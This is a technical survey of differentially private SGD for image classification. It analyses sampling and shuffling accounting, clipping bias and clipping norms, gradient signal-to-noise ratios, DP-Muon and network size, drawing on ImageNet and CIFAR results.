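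How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how large the sampling variance was to begin with. On ImageNet, it is tiny compared with the variance of the added noise when both are summed over all the weights. Clipping limits each gradient to length C, so the sampling variance of the average gradient is at most C²/B. The noise variance is dσ²C²/B² for a network with d weights. ResNet-50 has roughly 25 million weights, so with B = 16,384 and σ = 2.5 the sampling variance is at most about one ten-thousandth of the noise variance. This comparison may understate the effect of sampling variance, because the noise is spread evenly over all 25 million directions while the gradients may differ mainly in a few.

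Still, the bigger gains from large batches on ImageNet come from raising σ above the wall and using the saved budget to take fewer, less noisy steps. Sampling variance is unlikely to be the main reason they help.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that random sampling is valuable because it saves computation. In every case they studied, using more of the data in each step gave a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy, as far as the gradient's variance can measure it. The privacy gained by sampling a smaller batch did not make up for the extra noise.

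### Shuffling and Poisson sampling

All of these calculations assume Poisson sampling, so they do not strictly apply to the many runs that shuffle their data, including the one by De and colleagues. This mismatch dates back to the start of DP-SGD for deep networks. Abadi and colleagues, whose 2016 paper Chua and colleagues quote, shuffled their data for efficiency but assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis.

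Shuffling can leak more than Poisson sampling because its batches have a fixed size. Suppose each gradient is a single number, and the target of the attack contributes +1 while every other example contributes −1. Before noise is added, a batch without the target sums to −B, where B is the batch size. The batch with the target sums to −B + 2, because the target replaces another example. The other examples therefore help reveal which batch contains the target. Under Poisson sampling, the target's presence doesn't affect which other examples are in the batch, so they reveal nothing about where the target is.

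Chua and colleagues also found large gaps at other noise levels, in the same 10,000-step setting as their σ = 0.5 example. At σ = 1.3 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling. At σ = 0.4 and ε = 4, δ is below 0.000012 with Poisson sampling but at least 0.226 with shuffling, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. If ε is large enough, however, shuffling is more private than Poisson sampling.

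*Scalable DP-SGD* extended the analysis to several epochs and tested the effect on accuracy. The experiments trained models to predict clicks on online adverts, using a dataset of about 46 million examples and batch sizes from 1,024 to 262,144. With the same σ, Poisson sampling and shuffling gave similar results. When each method used the σ its own privacy analysis required, Poisson sampling did better at small ε and shuffling did slightly better at large ε. This second comparison favoured shuffling because it used a lower bound on shuffling's privacy loss, and the true loss may be higher.

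If the same is true of images, the ImageNet accuracies would hardly change with Poisson sampling, but the ε reported for the shuffled runs is in doubt. Shuffling is never less private than going through the data in a fixed order, which gives a simple upper limit on ε. In a fixed order, each image is used once per epoch, so a run of 920 epochs at σ = 2.5 has η² = 920/(2 × 2.5²) = 73.6, and ε is at most about 138. The true value for the run by De and colleagues is probably much closer to 8 than to 138, since shuffling hides when each image is used, but this is hard to prove. *Scalable DP-SGD* found that existing theorems about shuffling often give no improvement on the fixed-order limit, and *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) lists exact accounting for shuffling as an open problem.

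*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) measured how well an attacker could detect one example in models trained with shuffling. In the worst cases the measured ε was about four times the claimed one, though the excess was often visible only with small batches and strong attackers. For a small network trained on pictures of clothing at a claimed ε of 1, the measured value was 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. This suggests that runs with very large batches are less exposed, but it doesn't prove that the guarantee holds for batches of 1,000, because an attack can only show that the leakage is at least a certain amount.

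Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, but graphics processors work best with fixed sizes. To keep the size fixed, *Scalable DP-SGD* sets a maximum, drops random examples from any batch that exceeds it and fills smaller batches with blank examples. Batches averaging 16,384 ImageNet images would almost never reach a maximum set 5% above that average.

Some newer sampling methods keep most of the convenience of shuffling. In *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) assign each example to one random batch per epoch, independently of the others. They found that, at practical settings, this protects privacy about as well as Poisson sampling or better, with accuracy similar to shuffling at the same σ. In *Less Random, More Private*, Dong and Özgür (2026) have every example take part in the same number of steps. In more than 60 realistic configurations,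 this reduced the σ needed by up to 9.6%.

Long ImageNet runs probably have less to gain from that change. Under Poisson sampling, each image is used in about 920 of the 72,000 steps, with a standard deviation of only 30, so participation is already quite even. Reducing σ by 9.6% also lowers the effective noise only as much as an 11% larger batch would at the same σ.

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) raises a separate problem with dividing by the batch size. The usual analysis covers the noisy sum of gradients, but many programs then divide this sum by the expected batch size, Nq, or by the actual number of examples drawn. Adding one example to the dataset can change either number, and therefore the scale of the noise. An attacker can estimate that scale very accurately by comparing the noise on thousands of weights.

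Their attacks on real programs used datasets of four and five images, so the expected batch size differed by a quarter between them. All four programs they tested leaked more than the standard analysis allows. Attacking large datasets would have taken too much computation, so they calculated limits instead. For 60,000 images and a network of 1.5 million weights, the guarantee they could derive for dividing by Nq was still noticeably weaker than the usual one. This may indicate a violation but doesn't prove one, because their bound is exact only when every batch contains the whole dataset. They list *DiSK*, the optimiser with 36.89% accuracy on ImageNet, among the methods that rely on the incomplete analysis.

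The program avoids this problem if it divides by a constant fixed in advance, such as 16,384, regardless of the exact size of the dataset. The division is then post-processing and reveals nothing more about the data.

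## Is it the clipping or the noise that costs accuracy?

The noise reduces accuracy far more than the clipping does, at least in short training runs. With clipping and almost no noise, ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet was within about two points of ordinary training. Adding enough noise for even a weak privacy guarantee lowered it by another 50 points.

### Clipping with almost no noise

The ten-epoch ResNet-18 runs described above were part of a wider sweep by Kurakin and colleagues, which also covered ResNet-50 and much lower noise. They used batches of 1,024 and a clipping norm of 1 in all the runs, varied σ by a factor of 200,000, and retuned the learning rate at each noise level.

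| σ | Effective noise (σ/B) | ε | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.00055 | 4.6 | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.42 | 0.00041 | 13.2 | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| 0.28 | 0.00027 | 71 | 11.3% | 7.7% |
| 0.028 | 0.000027 | about 10⁷ | 45.7% | 44.3% |
| 0.0028 | 0.0000027 | 10⁹ | 55.4% | 58.8% |
| 0.0000028 | 0.0000000027 | 10¹⁵ | 56.4% | 58.6% |
| No clipping or noise | 0 | no guarantee | 58.7% | 62.1% |

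Clipping lowers accuracy by 2.3 points for ResNet-18 and 3.5 points for ResNet-50 when there is almost no noise. Raising the noise to the level needed for ε = 13.2 lowers it by a further 49.5 and 53.6 points, which is over 90% of the total drop for both networks.

The best private runs have an effective noise of 0.00015 (De and colleagues) and 0.000076 (the 39.2% record). Both values are in the range where ResNet-18's accuracy rises from 11.3% to 45.7% in the table. The best private runs made more updates than the runs in the table, so the accuracies aren't directly comparable, but a moderate reduction in noise evidently improves accuracy a lot in this range.

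The estimate of two to four points for clipping is rough. ResNet-50 scored a point lower at σ = 0.00028 than at σ = 0.0028, despite having less noise, so chance can move these results by about a point. Kurakin and colleagues also tuned the ordinary runs separately. With the learning rate they normally used for 90-epoch training, the ordinary networks reached only 57.6% and 60.5%. The clipped networks scored 1.2 and 1.9 points below those figures.

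A more serious limitation is that ten epochs is a short run. Ordinary ResNet-18 gains another 12 points or so by 90 epochs, and clipping might prevent some of that gain. A 40-epoch run by Kurakin and colleagues suggests that it does. ResNet-18 reached 61.7% in that run, with clipping and σ = 0.0028. Ordinary training reached 67.5% after 30 epochs and 70.3% after 60, so the gap at 40 epochs is between six and nine points. The small amount of noise explains some of this gap, and the learning rate, which they did not retune for the longer run, may explain some too.

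If clipping lowered the accuracy of the record-holding NF-ResNet-50 by as much, it would account for between a sixth and a quarter of the 36-point gap. This is only a guess, because the network is different and the separate losses from clipping and noise may not sum to the total loss. The sweep also omits the opposite case, noise without clipping, which researchers call Noisy-SGD.

### How clipping turns the average gradient

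Clipping can change the direction of the average gradient because it shortens some examples' gradients more than others. Suppose a batch contains three easy images with gradient (1, 0) and one hard image with gradient (0, 6), and C = 1. The true average is (0.75, 1.5). Clipping shortens the hard image's gradient to (0, 1) and leaves the others unchanged, so the average becomes (0.75, 0.25), which points 45 degrees away from the true average.

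Clipping can affect some groups of examples more than others. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) cites a 2019 experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which under-represented classes had larger gradients, so clipping shrank those gradients more. ImageNet's classes are similar in size, but some are much harder to learn than others.

A batch of 4,000 images with the same mix of easy and hard ones has exactly the same clipped average as the batch of four. More generally, each of the N training examples enters a batch with probability q = B/N, so the expected clipped average is

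(1/B) · Σ q · clip(gᵢ) = (1/N) · Σ clip(gᵢ)

The clipping bias is the difference between the average of the clipped gradients over the whole dataset and the average of the unclipped ones, (1/N) · Σ gᵢ. Neither average depends on the batch size, so for a given set of weights and a given clipping threshold C, the bias is the same with batches of 256 as with batches of 32,768.

Ordinary training clips only the average gradient of the batch. Averages over larger batches vary less, so clipping distorts them less. This doesn't help DP-SGD, because it clips each example's gradient before averaging.

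A larger batch can therefore reduce the noise in DP-SGD but not the clipping bias. With large enough batches, the bias would become the main obstacle to higher accuracy. Current private runs seem well short of that point, since ResNet-18 reached 61.7% with C = 1 and very little noise. That is 22 points above the private record, which was set with a larger network.

### When the bias stops training from converging

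*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives a simple example in which clipping leads to the wrong answer. A model with one weight, w, is trained on three examples. The loss on each is ½(w − a)², where a is −3, −3 and 9. The average loss is lowest at w = 1, where the three gradients are 4, 4 and −8 and cancel out. Clipping at C = 1 changes them to 1, 1 and −1, which average 1/3, so training moves w away from the best value.

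Training with clipping settles at w = −2.5, where two gradients of 0.5 cancel one clipped gradient of −1. Without clipping, the average gradient there is −3.5, so ordinary training would move w back towards 1. Larger batches and smaller learning rates don't help, because the clipped gradients average to zero at −2.5 instead of 1.

Clipping fails here because the gradients are lopsided: two examples pull moderately in one direction and one pulls hard in the other. Chen and colleagues proved that the problem is much milder when the gradients are symmetric around their average. Write g for the true gradient and ξ for the difference between one example's gradient and g. Symmetry means that ξ and −ξ are equally likely. After clipping, each such pair still points along the true gradient on average, or at worst contributes nothing. If g is no longer than ¾C, then

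E[g · clip(g + ξ)] ≥ ‖g‖² · Pr(‖ξ‖ < C/4)

The left side measures how far the average clipped gradient points in the right direction. When g is longer, ¾C‖g‖ replaces ‖g‖² in the bound.

The probability in the formula is the share of examples whose gradients are within C/4 of the average. If that share is zero, training can stall even with perfect symmetry. Chen and colleagues show this with two examples whose losses are lowest at −3 and 3. With C = 1, the clipped gradients are 1 and −1 for every w between −2 and 2, so they cancel even though the best value of w is 0. *Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls such a range a "lazy region".

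Real gradients may be close to symmetric, but the evidence is fairly weak. Chen and colleagues trained small networks with DP-SGD on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 and found that the gradients became more symmetric as training went on. They judged this mainly from random two-dimensional projections, which often look like symmetric bell curves even when the high-dimensional data are lopsided. Both datasets also have only ten classes, and gradients on ImageNet's 1,000 classes could look quite different.

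Koloskova and colleagues dropped the assumption of symmetry. Let s be the spread of the gradients, meaning the root-mean-square distance of one example's gradient from the average. They proved that clipped SGD can bring the length of the true gradient down to roughly

min(s, s²/C)

and that on some problems it can get no lower, however small the learning rate. When C is well above s, doubling it halves this remaining error. Their bound for DP-SGD divides the sampling variance by B but has no B in the bias term, which agrees with the calculation above. *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (2025) derives bounds that hold with high probability rather than on average, and these also contain a bias term.

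Koloskova and colleagues prove this worst-case lower bound with a deliberately lopsided problem, much like the first example from Chen and colleagues. The bound shows that clipping bias can persist indefinitely, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy an ImageNet model will lose.

### Choosing the clipping norm

A larger C reduces the bias but increases the noise, whose standard deviation in the averaged gradient is σC/B. De and colleagues divide the whole update by C, which makes the trade-off easier to see:

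w ← w − λ · [ (1/B) · Σ clip(gᵢ)/C + (σ/B) · ξ ]

Here ξ is again the standard Gaussian noise vector. The noise term no longer contains C, so C affects only the signal. Suppose every gradient has length 2. With C = 100, clipping does nothing, and each example contributes a vector of length 0.02. With C = 2, each contributes a vector of length 1, so the signal is 50 times larger while the noise stays the same.

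Lowering C below 2 has no further effect in this example, because clip(gᵢ)/C is then gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖, which has length 1. Real gradients differ in length, so DP-SGD clips more of them as C falls, and the average gives less weight to the long ones. Once C is below the length of the shortest gradient, both the bias and the noise stop changing.

For the same reason, lowering C and raising the learning rate cancel out in the standard update. If DP-SGD clips every gradient, the update is

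λC · [ (1/B) · Σ gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖ + (σ/B) · ξ ]

and only the product λC matters. A clipping norm of 1 with a learning rate of 4 gives the same update as a clipping norm of 0.1 with a learning rate of 40. Kurakin and colleagues found this pattern on ImageNet: their best settings lay along a curve where the learning rate times C was constant.

The pattern did not hold at the extremes, where very high learning rates with very low C made training less stable and less accurate. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, may be one reason. Bu and colleagues proved that the two settings are exactly equivalent for normalised gradients only if the weight decay changes too. When C falls tenfold and the learning rate rises tenfold, the weight decay must also fall tenfold.

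This link between C and the learning rate can make accuracy look more sensitive to clipping than it is. Bu and colleagues note that ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet can fall from 45% to 31% when C is twice its best value, and to 0.1% when C is four times that value. Raising C at a fixed learning rate makes the steps larger and adds more noise to each one. It also reduces clipping bias, so that bias can't be the cause of the drop. With De and colleagues' version of the update, the best learning rate was the same for every C they tried up to 1, so they fixed C at 1 for all their experiments. With adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each update by the size of recent gradients, a small C largely cancels out without any change to the learning rate.

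The best choice of C also depends on whether there is noise. Kurakin and colleagues got their highest accuracy without noise when C was above 10, where clipping had effectively stopped, but with noise the best C was always below 10. De and colleagues note that a wide range of small clipping norms can give near-optimal results, and suggest that reducing noise may therefore matter more than reducing clipping bias.

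### Alternatives to a fixed clipping norm

Adaptive clipping adjusts C during training, for example to match the median gradient length. The median depends on private data, so estimating it uses part of the privacy budget. Bu and colleagues object that this often replaces one setting with two, since someone must choose which quantile to use and how much of the budget to use estimating it. The gain in accuracy is also likely to be small if many values of C work about equally well with the right learning rate.

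Bu and colleagues propose automatic clipping, which removes C by replacing each gradient g with g/(‖g‖ + 0.01). Nearly all gradients then have a length just below 1. The constant 0.01 preserves some information about their original lengths, which helps training escape the lazy region. Bu and colleagues prove that the method converges if the gradients are symmetric. Its main practical benefit is that researchers need to search only over learning rates, which cut the amount of tuning about fivefold in their language experiments.

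Automatic clipping also greatly magnifies short gradients. An example's gradient of length 0.01, which standard clipping would leave alone, is scaled up to length 0.5. A variant called DP-PSAC avoids this by dividing the gradient by ‖g‖ + r/(‖g‖ + r), as *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) explains. With r = 0.01, the same gradient is scaled to length 0.02.

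*Curvature-Aware Clipping* (Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with a new one. When measuring a gradient's length, the new method gives less weight to coordinates where gradients are usually large, which reduces the bias. It adds more noise to those coordinates and less to the others, keeping the total noise variance the same. It estimates the usual sizes from earlier noisy gradients, so the estimates use no extra privacy budget. These are the methods' test accuracies on four image datasets.

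| Dataset | ε | Standard clipping | Automatic clipping | DP-PSAC | Curvature-aware clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 86.45% | 86.46% | 86.56% | 86.72% |
| CIFAR-10, with pre-training | 2 | 92.62% | 92.57% | 92.52% | 92.82% |
| ImageNette | 8 | 60.91% | 60.97% | 61.39% | 62.21% |
| CelebA | 8 | 88.49% | 88.61% | 88.55% | 88.67% |

The largest gain is 1.3 points on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the reported variation is about half a point for each method. The other gains are 0.3 points or less. None of these tests used all of ImageNet, and results on ten classes may not show how much clipping distorts the gradient with 1,000.

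Another approach corrects the bias without changing how clipping works. Chen and colleagues suggest adding Gaussian noise to each gradient before clipping it, to make the distribution more symmetric. If the noise has standard deviation k in each coordinate, their bound on the bias falls as 1/k². This worked on test problems with up to ten weights. But the guarantee is useful only if the noise vector also has a reasonable chance of being shorter than C/4. With ResNet-50's 25 million weights, the vector's length would be about 5,000k. With C = 1, k would have to be below about 0.00005, which makes the bound on the bias far too loose to be useful.

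*Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) instead introduces DiceSGD, an algorithm that keeps track of what clipping removes. It stores the running difference between the true gradients and the updates before noise, clips this stored error, and adds it to the next update. In the three-example problem above, the clipped gradients average 1/3 at the best value, w = 1. The stored error can settle at −1/3, which cancels this average, so w can stay at 1.

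DiceSGD brought much larger gains than the other methods. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an image model pretrained on ImageNet for three epochs, with ε = 2 and C = 1. DiceSGD raised accuracy from 95.2% to 97.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.0% to 86.3% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Non-private training reached 99.0% and 92.0%, so DiceSGD closed more than half of the gap on both datasets.

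Clipping seems to matter more in these experiments than in the ImageNet sweep, possibly because a pre-trained model needs only a few updates, so less noise builds up and clipping bias accounts for more of the lost accuracy. Feeding back the stored error also makes some updates larger, which could help in such a short run even if there were no bias to correct.

DiceSGD needs more noise than DP-SGD, by a constant factor, for the same privacy. Its stored error comes from unclipped gradients without noise, so it has to stay secret. When training on ImageNet from scratch, where noise causes most of the accuracy loss, the extra noise could hurt accuracy more than correcting the clipping helps.

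Gains from one setting don't always carry over to another. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) retested 11 recent techniques for private training. It reproduced the original results of all 11, but only seven fully delivered the claimed improvements on other datasets or networks.

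## How much of each update is signal?

Each private update combines the average of the clipped gradients with a noise vector. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio is the length of that average divided by the length of the noise vector. When the ratio is near zero, the update is almost a random step. In the best private ImageNet runs, the ratio is at most about 1.3 to 2.6. It is probably far lower, because those limits assume every image's gradient points in the same direction.

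The gradient ratio differs from the individual signal-to-noise ratio, η, which determines ε. The gradient ratio measures what all the examples in a batch contribute together to one update, and training goes better when it is large. η measures how far one example stands out from the noise over a whole run, so privacy requires it to be small. The two ratios can change independently. For example, doubling the number of weights in a network leaves η unchanged but makes the noise vector about 1.4 times as long.

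### The length of the noise

The noise on each weight in the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of σC/B. In a network with p weights, the squared length of the noise is a sum of p squares that average (σC/B)² each, so the length is very close to

(σC/B) · √p

ResNet-50 has p = 25 million weights, so √p is 5,000. The table gives the length of the noise for σ = 2.5 and C = 1. With C = 1, the averaged clipped gradient can't be longer than 1, which limits the ratio of signal to noise.

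| Batch size | Length of the noise | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 12.2 | 0.08 |
| 16,384 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| 32,768 | 0.38 | 2.6 |

The average clipped gradient has length 1 only if every gradient has length at least 1 before clipping and they all point the same way. If 16,384 clipped gradients of length 1 pointed in unrelated directions, their average would have a length of about 0.008, and the noise would be nearly 100 times as long. Real gradients point in partly similar directions, so the true ratio should lie between these extremes.

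A ratio below 1 does not prevent learning, because the noise partly cancels out over many updates. If the gradient stays about the same for 100 updates, the total signal is 100 times as long as in one update, but the total noise is only ten times as long, so a ratio of 0.1 per update becomes 1 over the 100 updates. This helps less when the gradient changes quickly.

Some evidence suggests that the best batch sizes are those where the noise is about as long as the clipping norm, C. In *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a small language model at ε = 8, with a fixed number of passes through the data. The best batch sizes were 5,000 to 10,000 for images and 1,024 to 4,096 for text, and both ranges gave noise roughly as long as C. The ImageNet runs, at 0.76 and 0.38, are in a similar range. The pattern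 is only empirical, and the paper's theory does not explain it.

### How the ratio changes during training

The ratio of signal to noise tends to fall as a model improves, because the gradients get shorter while the noise stays the same length. Anil, Ghazi and colleagues measured this in *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT* (2021). They trained BERT-Large, a language model with 340 million weights that learns to fill in missing words, from scratch on 346 million pairs of sentences. Every run used ε = 5.36 and 20,000 steps. Larger batches gave a higher ratio throughout training and better accuracy. The model filled in 38.5% of the missing words correctly with 32,768 examples per batch and 60.5% with about 2 million, compared with about 70% for non-private training.

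This is consistent with the rule that, for a fixed ε and number of steps, the effective noise does not depend on the batch size, because that rule holds only when σ is above about 2. Putting BERT's dataset and privacy budget into the formula for η shows that σ would reach 2 only at a batch size of nearly 4 million. All these batches were therefore below the privacy wall, where a larger batch reduces the noise.

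Because the ratio falls during training, Anil and colleagues increased the batch size as training went on. They started with 262,144 examples and rose in four stages to 1,048,576 over the first 7,500 steps. The model was as accurate as one trained with the largest batch throughout, but processed 14% fewer examples. Small batches are good enough early in training, when the gradients are large.

The noise can also shrink the gradients. Many networks contain normalisation layers that cancel out the overall size of the weights before them, so doubling those weights leaves the output unchanged but halves their gradient. Random noise gradually makes the weights larger, which shrinks their gradients and lowers the ratio further. Anil and colleagues countered this with much stronger weight decay than usual. This may not work for images, since De and colleagues found that weight decay lowered accuracy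 on CIFAR-10 and left it out of their ImageNet run.

In *NanoBatch Privacy*, Lee, Krell and colleagues (2022) found the same overall pattern in an image network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The ratio rose with batch size and dropped sharply after the tenth epoch. They also trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with σ = 0.3, which is too little noise for a useful privacy guarantee, but still needed batches of 65,536 for good results. Smaller batches did badly in the earliest stage of training, so too much noise can stop a network from starting to learn, as well as slow it down later.

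### Ten classes and a hundred

Shanmugam and colleagues, whose 2026 study proposes a way to clean up noisy gradients, measured the ratio on two datasets with the same number of images. They trained WRN-16-4, which has 2.7 million weights, at ε = 4 and averaged the ratio over the first epoch. The signal and noise lengths below are for CIFAR-10.

| Batch size | Ratio, CIFAR-100 | Ratio, CIFAR-10 | Noise length | Signal length | σ |
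|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 5.71 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 512 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 3.50 | 0.34 | 1.08 |
| 1,024 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.23 | 0.57 | 1.38 |
| 2,048 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 1.48 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| 4,096 | 0.20 | 1.75 | 1.01 | 1.76 | 2.49 |

The noise lengths agree closely with the formula above, but the signal lengths are harder to interpret. For fixed weights, averaging over more examples cannot increase the expected length of the average gradient, yet here the signal grows fivefold, probably because the runs were at different stages of training. The first epoch has only about 12 updates with batches of 4,096, compared with 195 with batches of 256, so the network has changed less by the end of the epoch.

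The signal length of 1.76 is a bigger problem, since an average of gradients clipped to length 1 cannot be longer than 1. The paper's supplement mentions clipping each layer separately, which could allow the whole gradient to be longer than 1. But the noise in the table is the right amount for a whole-gradient limit of 1, and with a higher limit it would give weaker privacy than the stated ε. The ratio of 1.75 may therefore be too high.

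At a batch size of 4,096, the ratio is nearly nine times lower on the dataset with 100 classes than on the one with ten. With more classes, the images' gradients probably point in more varied directions, so more of them cancel out. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, could have an even weaker signal.

Two datasets are too few to establish that trend, though. CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 and ImageNet about 1,280. The ImageNet runs use a different network and larger batches, and ImageNet has about 25 times as many images as either CIFAR dataset, which allows much less noise at the same ε. The measurements also cover only the first epoch, so they don't show what happens over hundreds of epochs.

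### A signal in a few directions

The overall signal-to-noise ratio can make an update look worse than it is. The noise is spread evenly over all directions, while the gradient is mostly concentrated in a few. A strong signal in one direction is obscured only by the noise in that direction.

Shanmugam and colleagues measure this concentration by treating the gradient of one layer as a matrix. They split the matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The effective rank, (Σsᵢ)²/Σsᵢ² for singular values sᵢ, is roughly the number of directions that matter. For example, singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.4. In one layer of their network, adding the noise raised the effective rank from 6 to 483.

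They then ask when the strongest direction is still recognisable. For a layer with m rows and n columns, the largest singular value of the noise is about (σC/B)(√m + √n). A 1972 theorem by Wedin says that the angle θ between the strongest direction with and without noise satisfies

sin θ ≤ (σC/B)(√m + √n) / (s₁ − s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest singular values of the clean gradient. The bound is below 1 when

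B > σC(√m + √n) / (s₁ − s₂)

One of the largest layers in ResNet-18 has 512 rows and 4,608 columns. On CIFAR-10 the gap s₁ − s₂ was 0.272. With B = 512 and σ = 1.04, the noise in this layer has a total length of 3.1, three times the maximum length of the whole averaged gradient under ordinary clipping. But the noise's largest singular value is only 0.18, which is less than the gap, so the layer meets the condition.

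This recovery condition, as Shanmugam and colleagues call it, guarantees nothing at the threshold, because sin θ ≤ 1 is true of any angle. In the example, the strongest direction could still be off by 43 degrees. Guaranteeing an angle of at most 30 degrees would take a gap twice as large as the noise. Missing the threshold also doesn't prove that the direction is lost. In simulations based on measured CIFAR-10 gradients, the cosine of the angle averaged 0.90 at a batch size of 256, where the overall ratio was just 0.06, and at least 0.99 at batch sizes of 1,024 and above.

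Below a certain strength, the signal cannot be found from a single noisy gradient. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) illustrates this with a layer of the language model RoBERTa. When the clean gradient's singular values were too small, the noisy gradient's singular values were practically the same as those of pure noise. Momentum can still help by averaging several gradients.

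Shanmugam and colleagues also report gaps for ImageNet, computed from one batch and a ResNet-18 with random weights. They calculate that 67% of the layers meet the condition at a batch size of 256 and all of them do at 8,192. However, six of the nine layers they list have exactly the same gap as in their CIFAR-10 table. One of these is a final layer with ten outputs, but an ImageNet network needs 1,000. Some CIFAR-10 values seem to have ended up in the ImageNet table, so the table is weak evidence about ImageNet.

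### Orthogonalising the noisy gradient

DP-Muon, the method in the 2026 study, is a private version of Muon, an optimiser developed for non-private training. It smooths the noisy gradients with momentum, then orthogonalises the resulting matrix, which keeps its directions but sets all its singular values to about 1. Orthogonalisation is post-processing, so it uses no extra privacy budget. Shanmugam and colleagues predict that it will help once the batch is large enough for the signal's directions to remain detectable despite the noise, and do harm with smaller batches.

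Their test on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small images in 200 classes, seems to support this. They trained WRN-16-4 at ε = 4.

| Batch size | σ | Steps | DP-SGD | DP-Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.04 | 4,850 | 21.1% | 19.2% |
| 2,048 | 1.32 | 2,400 | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| 4,096 | 1.74 | 1,200 | 17.6% | 20.4% |
| 8,192 | 2.35 | 600 | 12.0% | 18.9% |

DP-SGD's accuracy falls nine points as the batch grows, while DP-Muon's stays near 19%. The paper describes 12.0% as close to random guessing, which it puts at 5%, but random guessing among 200 classes would score 0.5%.

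All these runs lasted 50 epochs, so the run with the largest batch took only an eighth as many steps as the run with the smallest. DP-SGD may have done badly with large batches because it had too few updates, rather than because of the batch size itself. In the 39.2% ImageNet run, a larger batch with fewer steps improved accuracy.

The authors recognise this problem and try to separate the two effects with correlations across five batch sizes on CIFAR-10. DP-Muon's accuracy correlates at 0.87 with the signal-to-noise ratio and at −0.90 with the number of steps. These correlations can't separate the effects, because every increase in batch size both raised the ratio and cut the number of steps. A better test would change the number of steps while keeping the batch size and the noise fixed.

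Other results suggest that noise was not the main limit on DP-SGD in these experiments. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 2,048, relaxing the budget from ε = 2 to ε = 8 raised DP-SGD's accuracy only from 36.7% to 39.1%, while DP-Muon's rose from 41.2% to 50.8%. Shanmugam and colleagues report about 39% for DP-SGD at ε = 4, but De and colleagues had reached 71.9% with the same method, dataset, network and privacy budget. Their recipe also averaged the weights and used several altered copies of each image, but a difference of more than 30 points shows that the baseline had a lot of room to improve.

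Tuning also weakens the case for DP-Muon. On CIFAR-10, Shanmugam and colleagues used one learning rate for DP-SGD at every batch size. On CIFAR-100, where they tuned the learning rates, DP-SGD was ahead at every batch size up to 4,096, and DP-Muon was ahead only at 8,192, by 25.8% to 21.6%. Gaponov and colleagues tuned the learning rate and momentum separately for each optimiser and batch size. The differences on CIFAR-10 then largely disappeared, except at the smallest and largest batch sizes, 64 and 25,000. On text, their version of DP-Muon was best at small batches and Adam was best at medium ones, the reverse of what the recovery condition would suggest.

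It is also unclear why recovering a direction should make orthogonalisation useful. Suppose a noisy gradient has one signal direction with singular value 5 and 100 noise directions with singular value 1. The signal accounts for 20% of the squared length. Orthogonalisation sets every singular value to 1, which reduces the signal's share to about 1%.

A simpler explanation is that DP-Muon takes steps of about the same size however short the gradient is, which would help most in runs with few updates. Gaponov and colleagues prove a related result, that clipping mainly shortens the average gradient and Muon's update does not depend on that length. Clipping bias also changes the gradient's direction, and Muon does not remove that part.

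DP-Muon still brought a modest gain on the full ImageNet dataset. With NF-ResNet-50, batches of 32,768 and 120 epochs, it raised accuracy from 18.5% to 21.0% at ε = 4 and from 24.6% to 27.3% at ε = 8, averaged over three runs. The run that set the record of 39.2% used the same network and batch size at ε = 8, but trained for nearly four times as long. It is unclear whether the gain would persist in a longer, better-tuned run.

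### Are smaller networks better for private training?

Kurakin and colleagues argued that large networks should suffer more from the noise, because its length grows with the number of weights. When they varied the noise on ImageNet, ResNet-18 did beat ResNet-50 until the noise was almost gone. At σ = 0.42 and a batch size of 1,024, the noise had a length of about 1.4 in ResNet-18 and 2 in ResNet-50.

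De and colleagues reached a different conclusion on CIFAR-10. They compared WRN-16-4 with WRN-40-4, which has 40 layers and about three times as many weights.

| ε | WRN-16-4 | WRN-40-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 65.9% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 73.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 81.4% |

The larger network did better at every privacy budget except the strictest. At ε = 8, though, it had the advantage of larger batches (16,384 instead of 4,096) and twice as many altered copies of each image.

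A more controlled experiment in the same paper helps explain the disagreement. De and colleagues trained networks of 16 to 100 layers with σ = 2 and batches of 4,096, and tracked their accuracy as ε rose during training. Without altered images, the 16-layer network was best early on, and some deeper ones overtook it only much later. Averaging the gradient over 16 randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image before clipping put the 40-layer network clearly ahead by ε = 8. Using one altered copy did not have this effect. So the best size depends on how long training lasts and how good each gradient is. Kurakin and colleagues' sweep lasted ten epochs with fairly small batches, which favours a small network.

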